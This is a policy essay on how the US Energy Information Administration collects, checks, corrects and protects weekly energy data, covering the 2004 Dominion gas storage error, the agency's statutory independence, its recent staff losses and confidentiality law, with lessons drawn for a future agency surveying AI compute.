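The reporting week ends at 7 a.m. on Friday. Companies complete a spreadsheet, by hand or from their own systems, and upload it through a secure file transfer site. EIA does not accept weekly returns by email, fax or paper. If a company misses the deadline, EIA sends an automated email, then staff phone to ask what is holding up the return. EIA may also send a letter to companies that are persistently late.

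EIA then edits the returns, which in survey work means looking for entries that are missing, impossible or far from what the same respondent usually reports. Software can flag a terminal whose stocks have halved in a week, but someone may have to call to find out whether the fuel is gone or a clerk typed the number in the wrong row. For imports, EIA can also compare the returns with customs data.

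Where a company has not answered, has left an item blank or has reported a suspicious figure that EIA cannot confirm, EIA imputes a value, meaning that it fills the gap with an estimate. It uses the respondent's own recent history:

imputed value for next week = α × this week's reported value + (1 − α) × the value predicted for this week

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest report gets. Suppose α is 0.8, and a terminal reported 600,000 barrels this week when the formula had predicted 500,000. If the terminal does not report next week, EIA fills in 580,000 barrels (0.8 × 600,000 + 0.2 × 500,000). EIA generally sets α low for imports, because one week's cargoes are a poor guide to the next week's, and much higher for stocks and production.

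The formula treats a company that has not replied as if it were operating as usual. That is usually a safe assumption, but a hurricane that shuts a refinery could also keep its staff from filing, and the estimate would then show the refinery still running. For training runs, the assumption would often be wrong, because a developer that finishes a large run may use far less compute for training the next month. An AI agency would therefore do better to follow up on a missing return than to estimate it.

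The last step is to allow for the companies outside the weekly sample. EIA takes the most recent complete month and compares the total for all respondents with the total for those that also report weekly:

national estimate = (monthly total for everyone ÷ monthly total for the weekly respondents) × this week's total for the weekly respondents

Suppose terminals held 100 million barrels of gasoline in the latest complete month, 92 million of them at sites in the weekly sample. If those sites report 90 million barrels this week, the estimate is 100 ÷ 92 × 90, or about 97.8 million. But if stocks at the smaller sites outside the sample have meanwhile risen from 8 million barrels to 11 million, the true total is 101 million, and EIA has reported a fall when stocks rose. EIA acknowledges that the method gives acceptable results only while the shares of large and small companies stay fairly constant.

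An AI survey could avoid this problem for frontier developers by asking all of them. A cut-off might still make sense for data centers, which are more numerous, but the shares would need frequent checking because a single new site can change the total.

### The supply balance as a check

Crude oil that enters the supply system has to go somewhere, which gives EIA a way to test figures from different sources against each other. In simplified form, the balance is:

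production + imports + adjustment = refinery input + exports + increase in stocks

Importers report imports, refiners report how much crude they process, and tank farm and pipeline operators report most stocks. EIA estimates weekly exports from preliminary customs data. It also estimates weekly crude production, because none of the seven forms covers it. The adjustment is the number that makes the two sides of the crude balance equal.

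Suppose, using invented numbers, that production is 13.5 million barrels a day and imports are 6.0 million, for a supply of 19.5 million. Refineries take in 16.0 million, exports are 3.5 million, and stocks rise by 0.4 million, for a total of 19.9 million. The adjustment is the difference between the two totals, which is 0.4 million barrels a day, or 2.8 million over a week. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or some oil is entering the system in a way that the survey doesn't count.

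The adjustment does not show which figure is wrong, but its pattern over time can help. If it has the same sign for months, EIA is probably missing a source of oil or underestimating production. If its sign keeps changing, the cause is more likely timing, such as a cargo that one company counts as imported on Thursday and another counts as stock on Saturday. Errors that offset each other do not show up in the adjustment.

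The check works for crude oil because refiners report separately how much they use. Nobody reports how much gasoline the country burns each week, so EIA calculates "product supplied", its measure of demand, by adding production and imports, then subtracting exports and any increase in stocks. If a terminal reports too little gasoline in its tanks, the missing gasoline is counted as extra demand and the totals still balance. An AI agency would need to watch for the same problem when it compares chips, electricity and training runs, because a balance can expose an error only if somebody measures every part of it.

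Outside figures are not fully independent of EIA's. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, publishes its own weekly report on stocks, refining and imports, using copies of the same forms that companies send to EIA and EIA's monthly data as its benchmark. Comparing the two reports can reveal a processing error by one organization, but not a wrong number that a company sent to both. Private firms also estimate oil stocks from aerial and satellite images, but according to EIA they all use its data somewhere in their methods, if only to show clients that their estimates are credible.

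EIA corrects its weekly estimates mainly with monthly surveys, which are due on the 20th of the following month and whose results it treats as definitive. When the weekly estimate of crude production has moved too far from the monthly evidence, EIA resets it. The change can be small. In the *Weekly Petroleum Status Report* (2026) for the week ending 7 August, EIA raised estimated production by less than 50,000 barrels a day, or about 0.18%.

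### Release at a fixed hour

Anyone who saw EIA's figures early could trade on them. EIA therefore uses what it calls gatekeeper software to hold back the weekly report until 10:30 a.m., when it releases the data tables through signed URLs, which are web links containing a code that the server checks before it provides the file. The PDF and web page versions follow at 1 p.m. EIA and the American Petroleum Institute do not coordinate their figures before release or share any company's data.

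The companies' own figures can also be valuable before publication. In August 2004 the energy company Dominion (2004) announced a settlement with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines and storage. An employee at its services company and another at its energy trading unit had shared information that was not yet public. Dominion agreed to pay a $500,000 civil penalty and refund $4.5 million to gas storage customers. EIA's software can protect the national total, but it can't stop people inside a company from using the company's own figures before they are published.

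### The gas storage error of November 2004

Three months later, Dominion made a much more expensive mistake. EIA runs a separate weekly survey, Form EIA-912, of the natural gas that companies hold underground. Returns are due on Monday at 5 p.m., and EIA normally publishes the result on Thursday at 10:30 a.m. On Monday 22 November 2004, Dominion's staff prepared a correct return for the previous week. The clerical worker who was supposed to file it instead sent EIA a copy of the return for the week ending 24 September, when Dominion held about 30 billion cubic feet less gas.

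EIA included the September figure in its national estimate. On Wednesday 24 November, it reported that companies had withdrawn 49 billion cubic feet of gas from storage in a week, when market observers had expected between 13 and 25 billion. The country seemed to be using up its winter gas unusually fast. The price of the expiring December futures contract, an agreement to buy gas for delivery in December, rose by $1.18 that day to $7.98 per thousand cubic feet (Fletcher, 2004, *Natural gas prices surge ahead of holiday*), an increase of about 17%.

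EIA had a fair chance of catching the mistake. The file carried its September date, and on Monday Dominion had posted the correct storage level for its pipeline subsidiary on the subsidiary's website. After publishing, EIA asked Dominion to confirm its return and had the right file within 30 minutes, according to Dominion's December 2004 statement. If EIA had asked on Tuesday, it could have prevented the episode.

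Thanksgiving may have contributed to the error. Because of the holiday, EIA had scheduled the release for noon on Wednesday, according to its *Weekly Natural Gas Storage Report* (2004), which left about 43 hours to check the returns instead of the usual 65. An agency that published AI compute figures quarterly would have no reason to work this quickly and could confirm every large change with the company before publishing. It would need to, because in a survey of fewer than ten developers, one wrong file could distort the total even more than Dominion's did.

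EIA had the right figure on 24 November but did not publish it until 2 December, because a policy it had adopted in 2002 allowed revisions only in the next scheduled report, so that nobody would be caught out by a surprise release. Meanwhile, a Dominion employee who didn't know about the mix-up told the trade publication *Gas Daily* that the company's numbers were correct. The revision lowered the reported withdrawal by 32 billion cubic feet, which implies that the real withdrawal was about 17 billion, well within what the market had expected.

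Futures prices returned to normal after the correction, but by then many buyers had signed contracts for December gas at prices linked to the inflated market. Local gas companies usually pass such costs on to their customers. In *Jacquet et al v. Dominion Transmission, Inc. et al*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia cites an estimate, which the plaintiffs' complaint attributed to FERC, that the error would cost American consumers between $200 million and $1 billion. It is hard to know how much of the price rise would have happened without the error.

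Dominion appears to have paid no penalty for the error. FERC took sworn testimony and concluded that it was a clerical mistake. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures markets, also made inquiries. Dominion did pay the CFTC a $4.25 million penalty in 2006, but that was because its traders had knowingly given false price information to trade publications between 2000 and 2002 (CFTC 2006).

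Two gas customers sued Dominion in 2005 on behalf of consumers. The court dismissed the case in December 2010 under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from recalculating prices that a federal regulator has authorized. The judge treated market prices as authorized because FERC had chosen to let the market set them. Dominion tightened its procedures so that one manager sent the weekly return and a second, senior manager called EIA to verify the contents.

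In January 2005, EIA requested comments as it reconsidered its revision policy. It reported that it had revised the previous week's storage estimate in 10 of the 136 reports since May 2002. Survey data had caused two of the larger revisions, 32 billion cubic feet in November 2004 and 26 billion in July 2002. The largest, 41 billion, came from a change in EIA's methods or sample. EIA received 26 sets of comments, mostly from energy firms and trade groups, and 21 favored publishing important corrections before the next scheduled report.

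EIA's *Policy Statement* (2005) adopted a compromise that took effect that May. If corrections add up to at least 10 billion cubic feet, EIA announces between 1:00 and 1:10 p.m. on a federal workday that a revision is coming, and publishes it between 2:00 and 2:10 p.m. the same day. Some companies had wanted corrections at any hour. EIA worried that traders would then spread rumors of revisions and use automated programs to check its website continuously, which could overload the site. A fixed hour also gives small users a better chance of seeing the correction at the same time as large trading firms. EIA calculated that the rule would have caused only one unscheduled release between January 2003 and March 2005.

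The policy does not cover gas that a company reclassifies between "working" gas, which it can sell, and "base" gas, which has to stay underground to maintain pressure. Companies often choose when to reclassify, so a company could have known in advance that a market-moving revision was coming. EIA reports reclassifications only on the regular schedule. In 2015, EIA lowered the threshold for including revisions in the regular report from 7 billion to 4 billion cubic feet and kept the threshold for unscheduled revisions at 10 billion.

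## How the agency is kept separate from policy

EIA could publish the corrected gas storage figure in December 2004 without anyone's permission because Congress had exempted its reports from political review when it created the agency. According to the American Statistical Association's July 2024 profile, *Energy Information Administration*, none of the other 12 principal federal statistical agencies has such strong professional autonomy by law. The statute has not prevented EIA from losing a third of its staff since then. The president has also dismissed the head of another statistical agency after it published disappointing employment figures, and EIA's statute would not stop a president from dismissing EIA's head.

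### What the statute protects

Section 7135 of title 42 of the U.S. Code allows the Administrator of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) to collect and analyze information without approval from anyone else in the Energy Department. An assistant secretary cannot, for example, strike a question about coal plants from an EIA form. This rule binds only the department, so EIA still needs paperwork clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

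The rule on publication goes further by barring any other officer or employee of the United States from requiring the Administrator to get approval for the substance of a statistical or forecasting report before it is published. Congress first wrote this rule in 1976 for the director of EIA's predecessor, and that version remains in title 15 of the U.S. Code, alongside *Coordination by Director of energy information gathering activities of Federal agencies*. The inclusion of forecasts matters because they involve more judgment than a count of barrels and give officials more to dispute.

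The protection covers the substance of EIA's reports, but not the decision to prepare them. It also applies only before publication, so officials can attack a report afterward.

The Administrator must be "specially qualified to manage an energy information system" by professional background and experience. Congress did not define this further, so in practice the Senate decides whether a nominee qualifies. The same Act put a regulator, the Economic Regulatory Administration, in the department and required its head to be specially qualified to assess fairly the concerns of everyone affected by energy policy. Congress evidently thought that managing the data and regulating the industry required different qualifications.

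Congress also wanted outsiders to check EIA's work. Section 7135 still subjects EIA to an annual professional audit, but the details were in a provision of the 1974 Act that Congress repealed in 1995. Under that provision, a Professional Audit Review Team examined procedures and methods each year. EIA must still audit its own methods from time to time, publish the results, and release documentation with its reports. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can also review anything the department does. These checks are rather thin for an agency whose figures nobody may overrule, and a new AI agency would need a better audit requirement than one that depends on a repealed law.

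### What stays in political hands

Elected officials and their appointees control most of what EIA needs in order to operate.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the Administrator | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Removing the Administrator | The president alone, at any time |
| Budget | The president proposes it and Congress sets it |
| Number of staff | The administration, within the budget |
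| Paperwork clearance | OMB |
| Which surveys and reports to produce | The Administrator, unless Congress has required them |

Some of this is hard to avoid in a democracy, where Congress ought to decide how much to spend on statistics. The president's power to remove the Administrator is more worrying. EIA is one of only three principal statistical agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation, which offers some protection against an unsuitable appointee. But the Administrator serves at the president's pleasure (American Statistical Association, *Energy Information Administration (EIA)*, 2025), so the Senate has no say in a dismissal.

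Congress has limited the Administrator's choice of products by writing some of them into law. Section 7135 requires a survey of manufacturers' energy use at least every four years, an annual survey of renewable electricity and a monthly survey of demand for renewable motor fuels. These surveys still depend on funding. The section also requires a survey of commercial energy use at least every four years, but by 2024 tight budgets had led EIA to delay starting the next one.

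The energy secretary can also collect data without going through EIA. The secretary must delegate the department's data-gathering powers to the Administrator, but the delegation need not be exclusive, so another office in the department could in principle survey the same companies.

### The Evidence Act and the Trust Regulation

The 1977 statute protects EIA's reports but does not oblige the department to help produce them. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) was meant to fill that gap for every recognized statistical agency. It requires the agencies to produce timely and relevant statistics, be accurate and objective, keep respondents' answers confidential, and use those answers only for statistics. It also requires their parent departments to "enable, support, and facilitate" this work.

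OMB spelled out what that means in its 2024 Trust Regulation (5 CFR part 1321). Since 10 December 2024, a department has had to let its statistical agency publish without outside clearance and choose its own products, methods and release dates. The agency can answer questions from Congress and journalists about its statistics without the department editing the reply, unless the question concerns policy, budgets, management or a legal dispute. Department staff may not comment publicly on figures before their release. If the department's press office distributes the figures, it may not alter them without permission.

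The rule also covers resources. Each department must submit a separate budget request for its statistical agency and let the agency's head join discussions of the request with OMB. If the department and the agency agree that the request is too small for the agency to do its job, the department must explain in writing what the agency would have to give up. A statistical agency can also buy its own software or services when the department's are inadequate. These provisions do not guarantee the agency any particular number of staff.

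The regulation also requires the OMB official in charge of paperwork clearance to delegate decisions on statistical agencies' forms to the chief statistician of the United States, who coordinates federal statistics. A career civil servant held that post until July 2025, when OMB announced the appointment of Mark Calabria (Congressional Research Service, *The Chief Statistician of the United States*, 2026). By January 2026 the chief statistician was Stuart Levenbach, an OMB official whom President Trump had nominated to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Bloomberg Law, *Stuart Levenbach, Trump’s CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician*, 2026).

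A rule that was probably meant to leave these decisions to a professional statistician has therefore given them to political appointees. This may make it easier for EIA to ask questions the White House wants answered, such as those in the backup generator survey, but a survey the White House doesn't want could face a much slower review.

The regulation is still in force, but nobody has properly tested it. Departments have until 10 December 2026 to revise any policies that hinder their statistical agencies. From that date, each department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, must check compliance at least once every three years. The chief statistician must then post the recommendations and track whether the departments act on them.

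Enforcement looks weak. The rule calls for standards on how to deal with a statistical agency that persistently breaks it, but sets no penalty for a department that breaks it. Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, asked at a webinar in November 2025 what would happen if a department did not comply. *The Public Trust Rule Turns One* (Wogan, 2025) also reports that OMB had withheld money from the council of inspectors general, which is supposed to write the guidance for the reviews.

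In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricted the methods that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may use to protect respondents' confidentiality. The order may have broken the regulation, which leaves such choices to the statistical agency. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) write in *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, that the order seems to directly undermine the regulation.

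### EIA's staff losses

EIA's staff fell 34%, from the equivalent of 371 full-time employees in fiscal year 2024 to 246 in fiscal year 2026, according to the budget documents that Pierson and colleagues use. Most of the drop came at the end of fiscal year 2025, when many employees who had accepted buyouts left the payroll. The administration had also dismissed recent hires across the government and ordered staff back to the office.

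The administration, not Congress, decided to make these staff cuts. EIA's budget stayed at about $135 million, which after inflation was a loss of roughly 5% over two years, far too little to explain the departure of a third of the staff. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 set the lower staff number as the new level.

Adam Sieminski, EIA's Administrator from 2012 to 2017, said on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that the natural gas division happened to lose more people than other divisions. That division produces the weekly gas storage report, the only energy statistic among the government's principal economic indicators. Dominion's mistake in 2004 showed how much can depend on EIA staff having time to call a company about an odd number.

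EIA dropped or delayed a number of products during 2025.

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Annual solar panel shipments | Discontinued |
| Monthly solar panel shipments | Postponed from March to May, then to July, then removed from the schedule |
| Petroleum storage capacity | Not published that year |
| *International Energy Outlook* | 2025 edition probably canceled because of staff losses |
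| Uranium marketing | Postponed from June to September |
| Underground gas storage capacity, energy-related carbon emissions, and annual uranium production | Delayed |

The solar reports are the most likely to arouse suspicion, because the administration prefers fossil fuels. EIA said it ended the annual one because the data were no longer worth the burden of collecting and publishing them. But the list also includes reports on petroleum, gas and uranium, so a general staff shortage is a more likely explanation than a campaign against solar power. EIA had also been making cuts before 2025. By mid-2024 it had suspended one report on fuel suppliers and part of the data collection for another on petroleum prices and sales.

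In July 2024 the American Statistical Association, the professional body for US statisticians, rated EIA's autonomy as good, the Energy Department's support as strong, and EIA's budget and staffing as challenging. It identified no threats or vulnerabilities. In December 2025 it downgraded EIA's resources to weak, a rating it reserves for agencies whose efforts to meet their duties under the Evidence Act are "severely challenged". It did not update its ratings for autonomy or departmental support, because statistical agencies and their departments were sharing so little information with outsiders. But it took the staff cuts as a sign that EIA lacked the support the Act requires.

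Pierson and colleagues issued no new ratings in July 2026. They found EIA's leadership posts filled after a restructuring announced in June, while only six of the 13 agencies had permanent heads. They also found seven agencies hiring, but EIA was not one of them.

The association campaigns for statistical agencies, and some of its assessors used to work in federal statistics, but there is little reason to doubt the main finding because the staffing figures are the administration's own. If anything, the 2024 assessment was too generous. It did not list the president's power to remove the Administrator or the administration's power to shrink the staff as vulnerabilities, although both powers already existed.

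### Tristan Abbey's plans

Tristan Abbey became Administrator on 25 September 2025, after most of the cuts. He had worked in the White House and for Republicans on the Senate's energy committee. Sieminski and some other former Administrators wrote in support of his nomination, and Abbey told senators he would provide objective data and protect EIA's reputation.

In his first interview in the job, that December, Abbey argued that EIA had become "insular" over the previous decade. He called its analytical independence "absolutely important", but thought that protecting it had made EIA less relevant (Bikales 2025, *EIA to launch minerals, data center surveys in modernization push*). Whittlestone and Clark had a similar fear about an AI measurement body.

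Most of Abbey's plans followed from that complaint. He wanted surveys of data centers, because policymakers in Washington were preoccupied with them, and of vanadium, zirconium and graphite, which he thought people neglected in favor of nickel and lithium. He was considering an office in Houston so that staff could visit refineries, oil fields and data centers. He also planned to cut overlapping products, and gave the example of EIA's gas storage report, storage dashboard and weekly gas report. He suggested splitting the long-range outlook into medium-term and long-term projections, and he wanted staff to be able to use AI to analyze data before publication. Axios' *New energy analysis boss plans data center info harvest* reports that he called EIA "well resourced" but said it would be good to be able to bring in new people.

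These are mostly sensible ideas, and EIA has since piloted its data center survey. Demand for the survey isn't partisan, since Senators Warren and Hawley wanted much the same information. But Abbey's plans show how much an Administrator can change without altering any figures. If a future Administrator stopped measuring something that embarrassed the White House, the official reason might also be redundancy or lack of relevance. The rule against outside approval wouldn't prevent this, because the decision would be EIA's own.

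### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because he was unhappy with its employment figures, which were weaker than expected and included revisions to some earlier figures. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) describes the accusations against McEntarfer as unfounded. Sieminski pointed out that such revisions happen all the time, and called the dismissal "fire the messenger". EIA also revises its weekly figures when better data arrive, so its Administrator could face the same accusation.

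The bureau still had no permanent head in July 2026, nearly a year later. A Senate committee advanced the president's nominee on 15 July. Twelve of the bureau's 36 leadership posts were vacant at the start of July, and its workforce had fallen by about 20% since fiscal year 2024. The administration has proposed moving the bureau from the Labor Department to the Commerce Department. The bureau has started hiring again, but it is also switching its state-level survey of job openings from monthly to annual publication.

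The dismissal may have reduced public trust, though the evidence is modest. In surveys for the American Statistical Association, the share of US adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 55% in August and 52% in September. The agencies had plenty of other bad news that year, so the dismissal may account for only part of this small decline.

### Did legal independence hold?

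The best evidence that EIA stayed separate from policy is the *Annual Energy Outlook* it published in spring 2025. The outlook projected rapid growth in renewable energy and less reliance on coal, oil and gas, which was awkward for an administration that wanted more fossil fuels. The Energy Department criticized the outlook, but only after EIA had published it.

EIA's method also made the outlook easier to defend. In its main projection, the reference case, EIA assumes that current laws and regulations stay as they are. When Sieminski ran the agency, tax credits for wind and solar power were always about to expire, so EIA assumed in the reference case that they would. Congress kept renewing them, and EIA kept underestimating solar power as a result. EIA also published an alternative projection in which the credits continued, and it proved more accurate. Critics asked why EIA did not make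 the alternative its main projection. Sieminski answered that a statistical agency should not try to predict what Congress will do.

The 2025 outlook drew the opposite complaint, that it showed too much renewable energy. Sieminski was not worried, because the next outlook would automatically include the new administration's policies. A fixed rule like this sometimes gives worse forecasts, but it makes it harder for officials to push for the answer they want. An AI agency would also need such a rule if it forecast compute as well as counting it.

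Other evidence also suggests that the law worked. Bowen and colleagues found few if any changes in 2025 to the formal safeguards for statistical agencies. They describe the staff cuts as part of a government-wide effort in which statistical agencies were not necessarily the main targets, so there is no particular reason to think the administration was punishing EIA for its figures. In October 2026, EIA was still publishing its weekly petroleum and gas reports and its short-term and annual outlooks.

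Staff losses are the first evidence for the view that independence meant little in practice. EIA has the strongest statutory autonomy of the 13 agencies, but it lost a larger share of its workforce than the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau. The comparison is crude because the agencies belong to different departments and the National Agricultural Statistics Service lost even more than EIA. Still, there is no sign that EIA's legal protection saved any jobs. The Evidence Act's duty of support did not stop the cuts either.

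Agency heads might also censor themselves. After McEntarfer's dismissal, every agency head who serves at the president's pleasure knows that an unwelcome number might get them fired. EIA's Administrator might delay a difficult report or never start it, and outsiders would probably not find out. The lack of any known interference with EIA's figures is therefore reassuring but not conclusive. A Brookings (2026) paper is more pessimistic about the whole system and describes the safeguards on statistical agencies' political independence as deteriorating.

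On balance, the law seems to have kept officials from editing EIA's reports, as Congress intended. It never offered much protection against an administration that wanted a smaller agency or a more compliant Administrator. Congress could give the head of an AI agency a fixed term and allow removal only for good cause, but the constitutionality of such limits is contested. Listing the required AI statistics in law and funding them separately would be legally safer.

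Political support may matter as much as legal drafting. Potok has found that the most effective oversight comes from data users who can complain directly to members of Congress. EIA has many such users. Its website gets about 2 million visits a month, and traders would notice within minutes if the Wednesday petroleum report did not appear. A new survey of AI compute would have few regular users at first, and some of the companies answering it might welcome its cancellation.

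## How company data are protected by law

EIA makes one of two promises to companies that must answer its surveys. On some forms, it promises to keep the answers from the public where the law allows, but warns that other parts of the government may obtain them and use them against the company. On others, it pledges under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) to use the answers only for statistical purposes. The weekly petroleum forms, which EIA uses to produce some of its best-known figures, carry the first, weaker promise.

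### The two promises

The energy statutes of the 1970s give companies a weaker promise of confidentiality. Section 7135 of the U.S. Code requires EIA's Administrator to promptly give any other office in the Energy Department the information it requests, if that office decides the information relates to its work. Any duly established committee of Congress can also get EIA's energy information on request. The Code then treats the data as the committee's property, so the rules of the committee and its chamber largely determine who else can see them.

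Members of the public can also request the data under the Freedom of Information Act, but they will probably get little. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly enough to cover most figures that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. The main weakness of the older promise is therefore in what it allows the government itself to do with the data.

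Congress passed CIPSEA in December 2002 and re-enacted it as part of the Evidence Act. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may disclose them in identifiable form only for statistical purposes, unless the respondent gives informed consent. Data are identifiable if someone could recognize the respondent from them, directly or by inference. CIPSEA also names the older energy statutes, including the provision for congressional committees, and bars EIA from using them to release pledged data for nonstatistical purposes.

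| Who wants a company's answers | Older energy statutes | CIPSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Another Energy Department office | EIA must supply them on request | Statistical use only |
| A regulator or prosecutor | EIA must supply them for official use, in the Justice Department's view | No, unless the company consents |
| A congressional committee | EIA must supply them on request | Statistical use only |
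| A court | A judge can order EIA to produce them | Not for deciding a case about the company, though courts have rarely tested this |
| A freedom-of-information requester | No, if they are trade secrets or confidential commercial information | No |
| Maximum penalty for an official who leaks them | One year in prison, a fine and loss of the job | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

The one-year penalty comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes only disclosures that no other law authorizes. An EIA employee therefore commits no crime under that Act by sending a refinery's survey response to a Justice Department lawyer who requests it. Sending the response could be a felony, however, if it was covered by a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge.

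EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) lists 11 surveys that carried the stronger pledge in 2018. They included the weekly gas storage survey (Form EIA-912), the monthly survey of oil and gas production (EIA-914) and the annual survey of uranium marketing (EIA-858), all of which EIA still runs. The list omits the seven weekly petroleum forms, EIA-800 to EIA-809, and coal surveys such as Form EIA-3, which EIA sends every quarter to industrial and commercial coal users. Census law protects the answers to a few other surveys, such as the *2022 Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey*, which the Census Bureau administers for EIA.

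The difference between gas and petroleum is partly a historical accident. Many of EIA's surveys began as tools for both energy regulation and statistics. After Congress ended the regulation, EIA continued the surveys for statistics alone, but the old sharing rules stayed in the statutes.

Nearly all companies return the petroleum forms, although EIA could pass their answers to a prosecutor. A legal duty to reply is evidently enough to get a response, even without functional separation to keep the answers from regulators. It is harder to know whether the answers are as candid as they would be under CIPSEA. Oil companies also have less to fear from an honest answer than they did in the 1970s, because the government no longer controls their prices. An AI developer that expected a large training run to trigger new legal duties would have more to fear than oil companies do now.

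Some regulators also make good use of identifiable data. In comments to EIA, FTC (2001) staff noted that antitrust and regulatory agencies often evaluate mergers with models of the power grid, which may depend on EIA's figures for individual power plants. If EIA had collected all its electricity data under a strict confidentiality pledge, those agencies would have had to collect the figures themselves.

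### How earlier promises failed

The United States has made stronger promises than EIA's and broken them. President Taft assured the public in 1910 that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required" for the census. During the First World War, officials used that census to find and prosecute men who had avoided the draft. According to a source cited in Anderson and Seltzer's *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, the Census Bureau released personal information on several hundred young men.

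By 1929 Congress had written confidentiality into the census statute, but it suspended the protection during World War II. The Justice Department had wanted intelligence agencies to have access to census returns since 1939. The Commerce Department and the Census Bureau objected, and President Roosevelt dropped the idea before the 1940 census. In May 1941 a new census director, J. C. Capt, proposed similar access for defense agencies. The Senate agreed, but a suspicious House committee did not advance the bill. After Pearl Harbor, Capt suggested adding the provision to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942.

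Under that Act, the Commerce Secretary could give any census record to any agency whose head requested it in writing for the war effort. The Act also covered records the department already held, so people who had answered under the earlier promise of confidentiality lost its protection. The pressure to break that promise had come from the head of the agency that made it, so independence from policy officials would not have prevented that pressure.

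Congress ended the suspension after the war, but the public took decades to learn how officials had used it. The Census Bureau acknowledged in 2000 that its tabulations for small areas had helped the Army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 2007 historians published documents showing that in August 1943 the bureau had also given the Treasury Department, which then ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The disclosure appears to have been legal, because Congress can lift a statutory promise of confidentiality and had done so during the war.

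The next failure involved oil companies. The Bureau of Mines, whose fuel statistics EIA later took over, ran voluntary surveys that let companies tick a box to keep their answers from everyone except defense agencies. In early 1957, after the Suez crisis had disrupted Europe's oil supply, U.S. gasoline prices rose sharply. The Justice Department was investigating the major oil companies for price fixing, and in February the Attorney General asked the Interior Department for all its petroleum files, including the bureau's.

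Marling Ankeny, the bureau's director, objected strongly. He later pointed out that a few large firms produced much of the oil, so the statistics would be worthless if even one of them stopped answering. He suggested that the Justice Department subpoena the companies instead. Interior officials supported Ankeny at first but gave in that September.

The legal argument was about the Federal Reports Act, which Congress had passed in December 1942. The act let one agency give confidential data to another that could itself require the same data under criminal penalties. Statisticians thought this would allow two statistical agencies to share one survey and spare companies a second form. Justice Department lawyers believed they also qualified, because the grand jury they were working with could subpoena the records. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, disagreed but concluded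 that they had no authority to stop the transfer.

In November 1958 Peyton Stapp, one of those officials, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". He feared that companies would stop answering all government surveys. His fear was reasonable, but we can't tell from the case whether he was right, because officials kept it quiet. The prosecutors gained little. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies, but a judge acquitted them in February 1960, as soon as the prosecution had presented its case.

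### The St. Regis case

The Census Bureau had a stronger statute than the Bureau of Mines, so the FTC's antitrust investigators looked for a way around it. Many companies kept copies of the forms they had sent to the Census Bureau, and the FTC began to subpoena those copies.

Edwin Goldfield, a Census Bureau official in the 1950s, said in a 1991 interview that he had told the FTC's staff they had the power to copy the census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it to any company they liked. They replied that this wouldn't work, because a company would fill in a confidential census form honestly but would treat the same questions from the FTC as a demand to testify against itself. Goldfield was recalling conversations from over 30 years earlier, and he was on one side of the dispute. If his account is accurate, even the enforcers believed that functional separation made companies' answers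 more truthful, and they wanted the census forms for that reason.

The St. Regis Paper Company refused to give the FTC the copies it had kept of its 1958 census reports, and the FTC sought penalties of $100 a day. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether such copies were confidential. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, six to three. Justice Tom Clark reasoned that the census statute restricted only the officials who received the reports, and that Congress could amend it. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, accused the majority of "picayunish haggling" over the scope of a promise that he said any ordinary reader would take to cover the whole government.

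There is some evidence that the dispute did harm. In June 1961, while the case was pending, Census Director Richard Scammon wrote to the Justice Department that reports from some of the largest companies were missing in a few of the bureau's basic series. He also saw more reluctance to supply data voluntarily. Scammon was trying to stop further subpoenas and gave no numbers, so his letter is weak evidence of the effect's size.

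Congress accepted Clark's invitation within a year, in an amendment that President Kennedy signed in October 1962. The amendment makes a company's copies of its census reports immune from legal process and bars anyone from using them as evidence without the company's consent. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had wanted Congress to open the original returns to antitrust enforcers instead, because he thought it absurd for one part of the government to hide evidence of lawbreaking from another.

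The amendment covered only the Census Bureau. CIPSEA has no equivalent clause, so a prosecutor who can't get a return filed with EIA under a confidentiality pledge might still try to subpoena the company's copy, as the FTC did. A law that creates a compulsory AI survey should explicitly cover the company's copy too. This would protect the return but not the facts in it, so a regulator with the right legal powers could still ask a developer for the same figures or demand the underlying records.

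### The 1991 opinion and the stronger promise

EIA faced the same problem almost from the start. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), eight large energy companies went to the federal district court in Delaware to challenge an order to file Form EIA-28, a detailed financial report that Congress had required. EIA had sent the form to just 27 companies, and it had criteria for giving the Justice Department, the FTC and others answers that identified the company. The companies lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981). Justice Lewis Powell dissented, noting that the government had made 7,200 requests for information about virtually every aspect of the companies' finances and that it released the answers on request.

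A decade later, oil prices rose after a heating oil crisis in December 1989 and again during the Persian Gulf crisis. The Justice Department investigated alleged price fixing and asked EIA for data on individual companies. EIA refused because it believed statistical confidentiality covered the data, and the Justice Department closed the investigation without seeing them.

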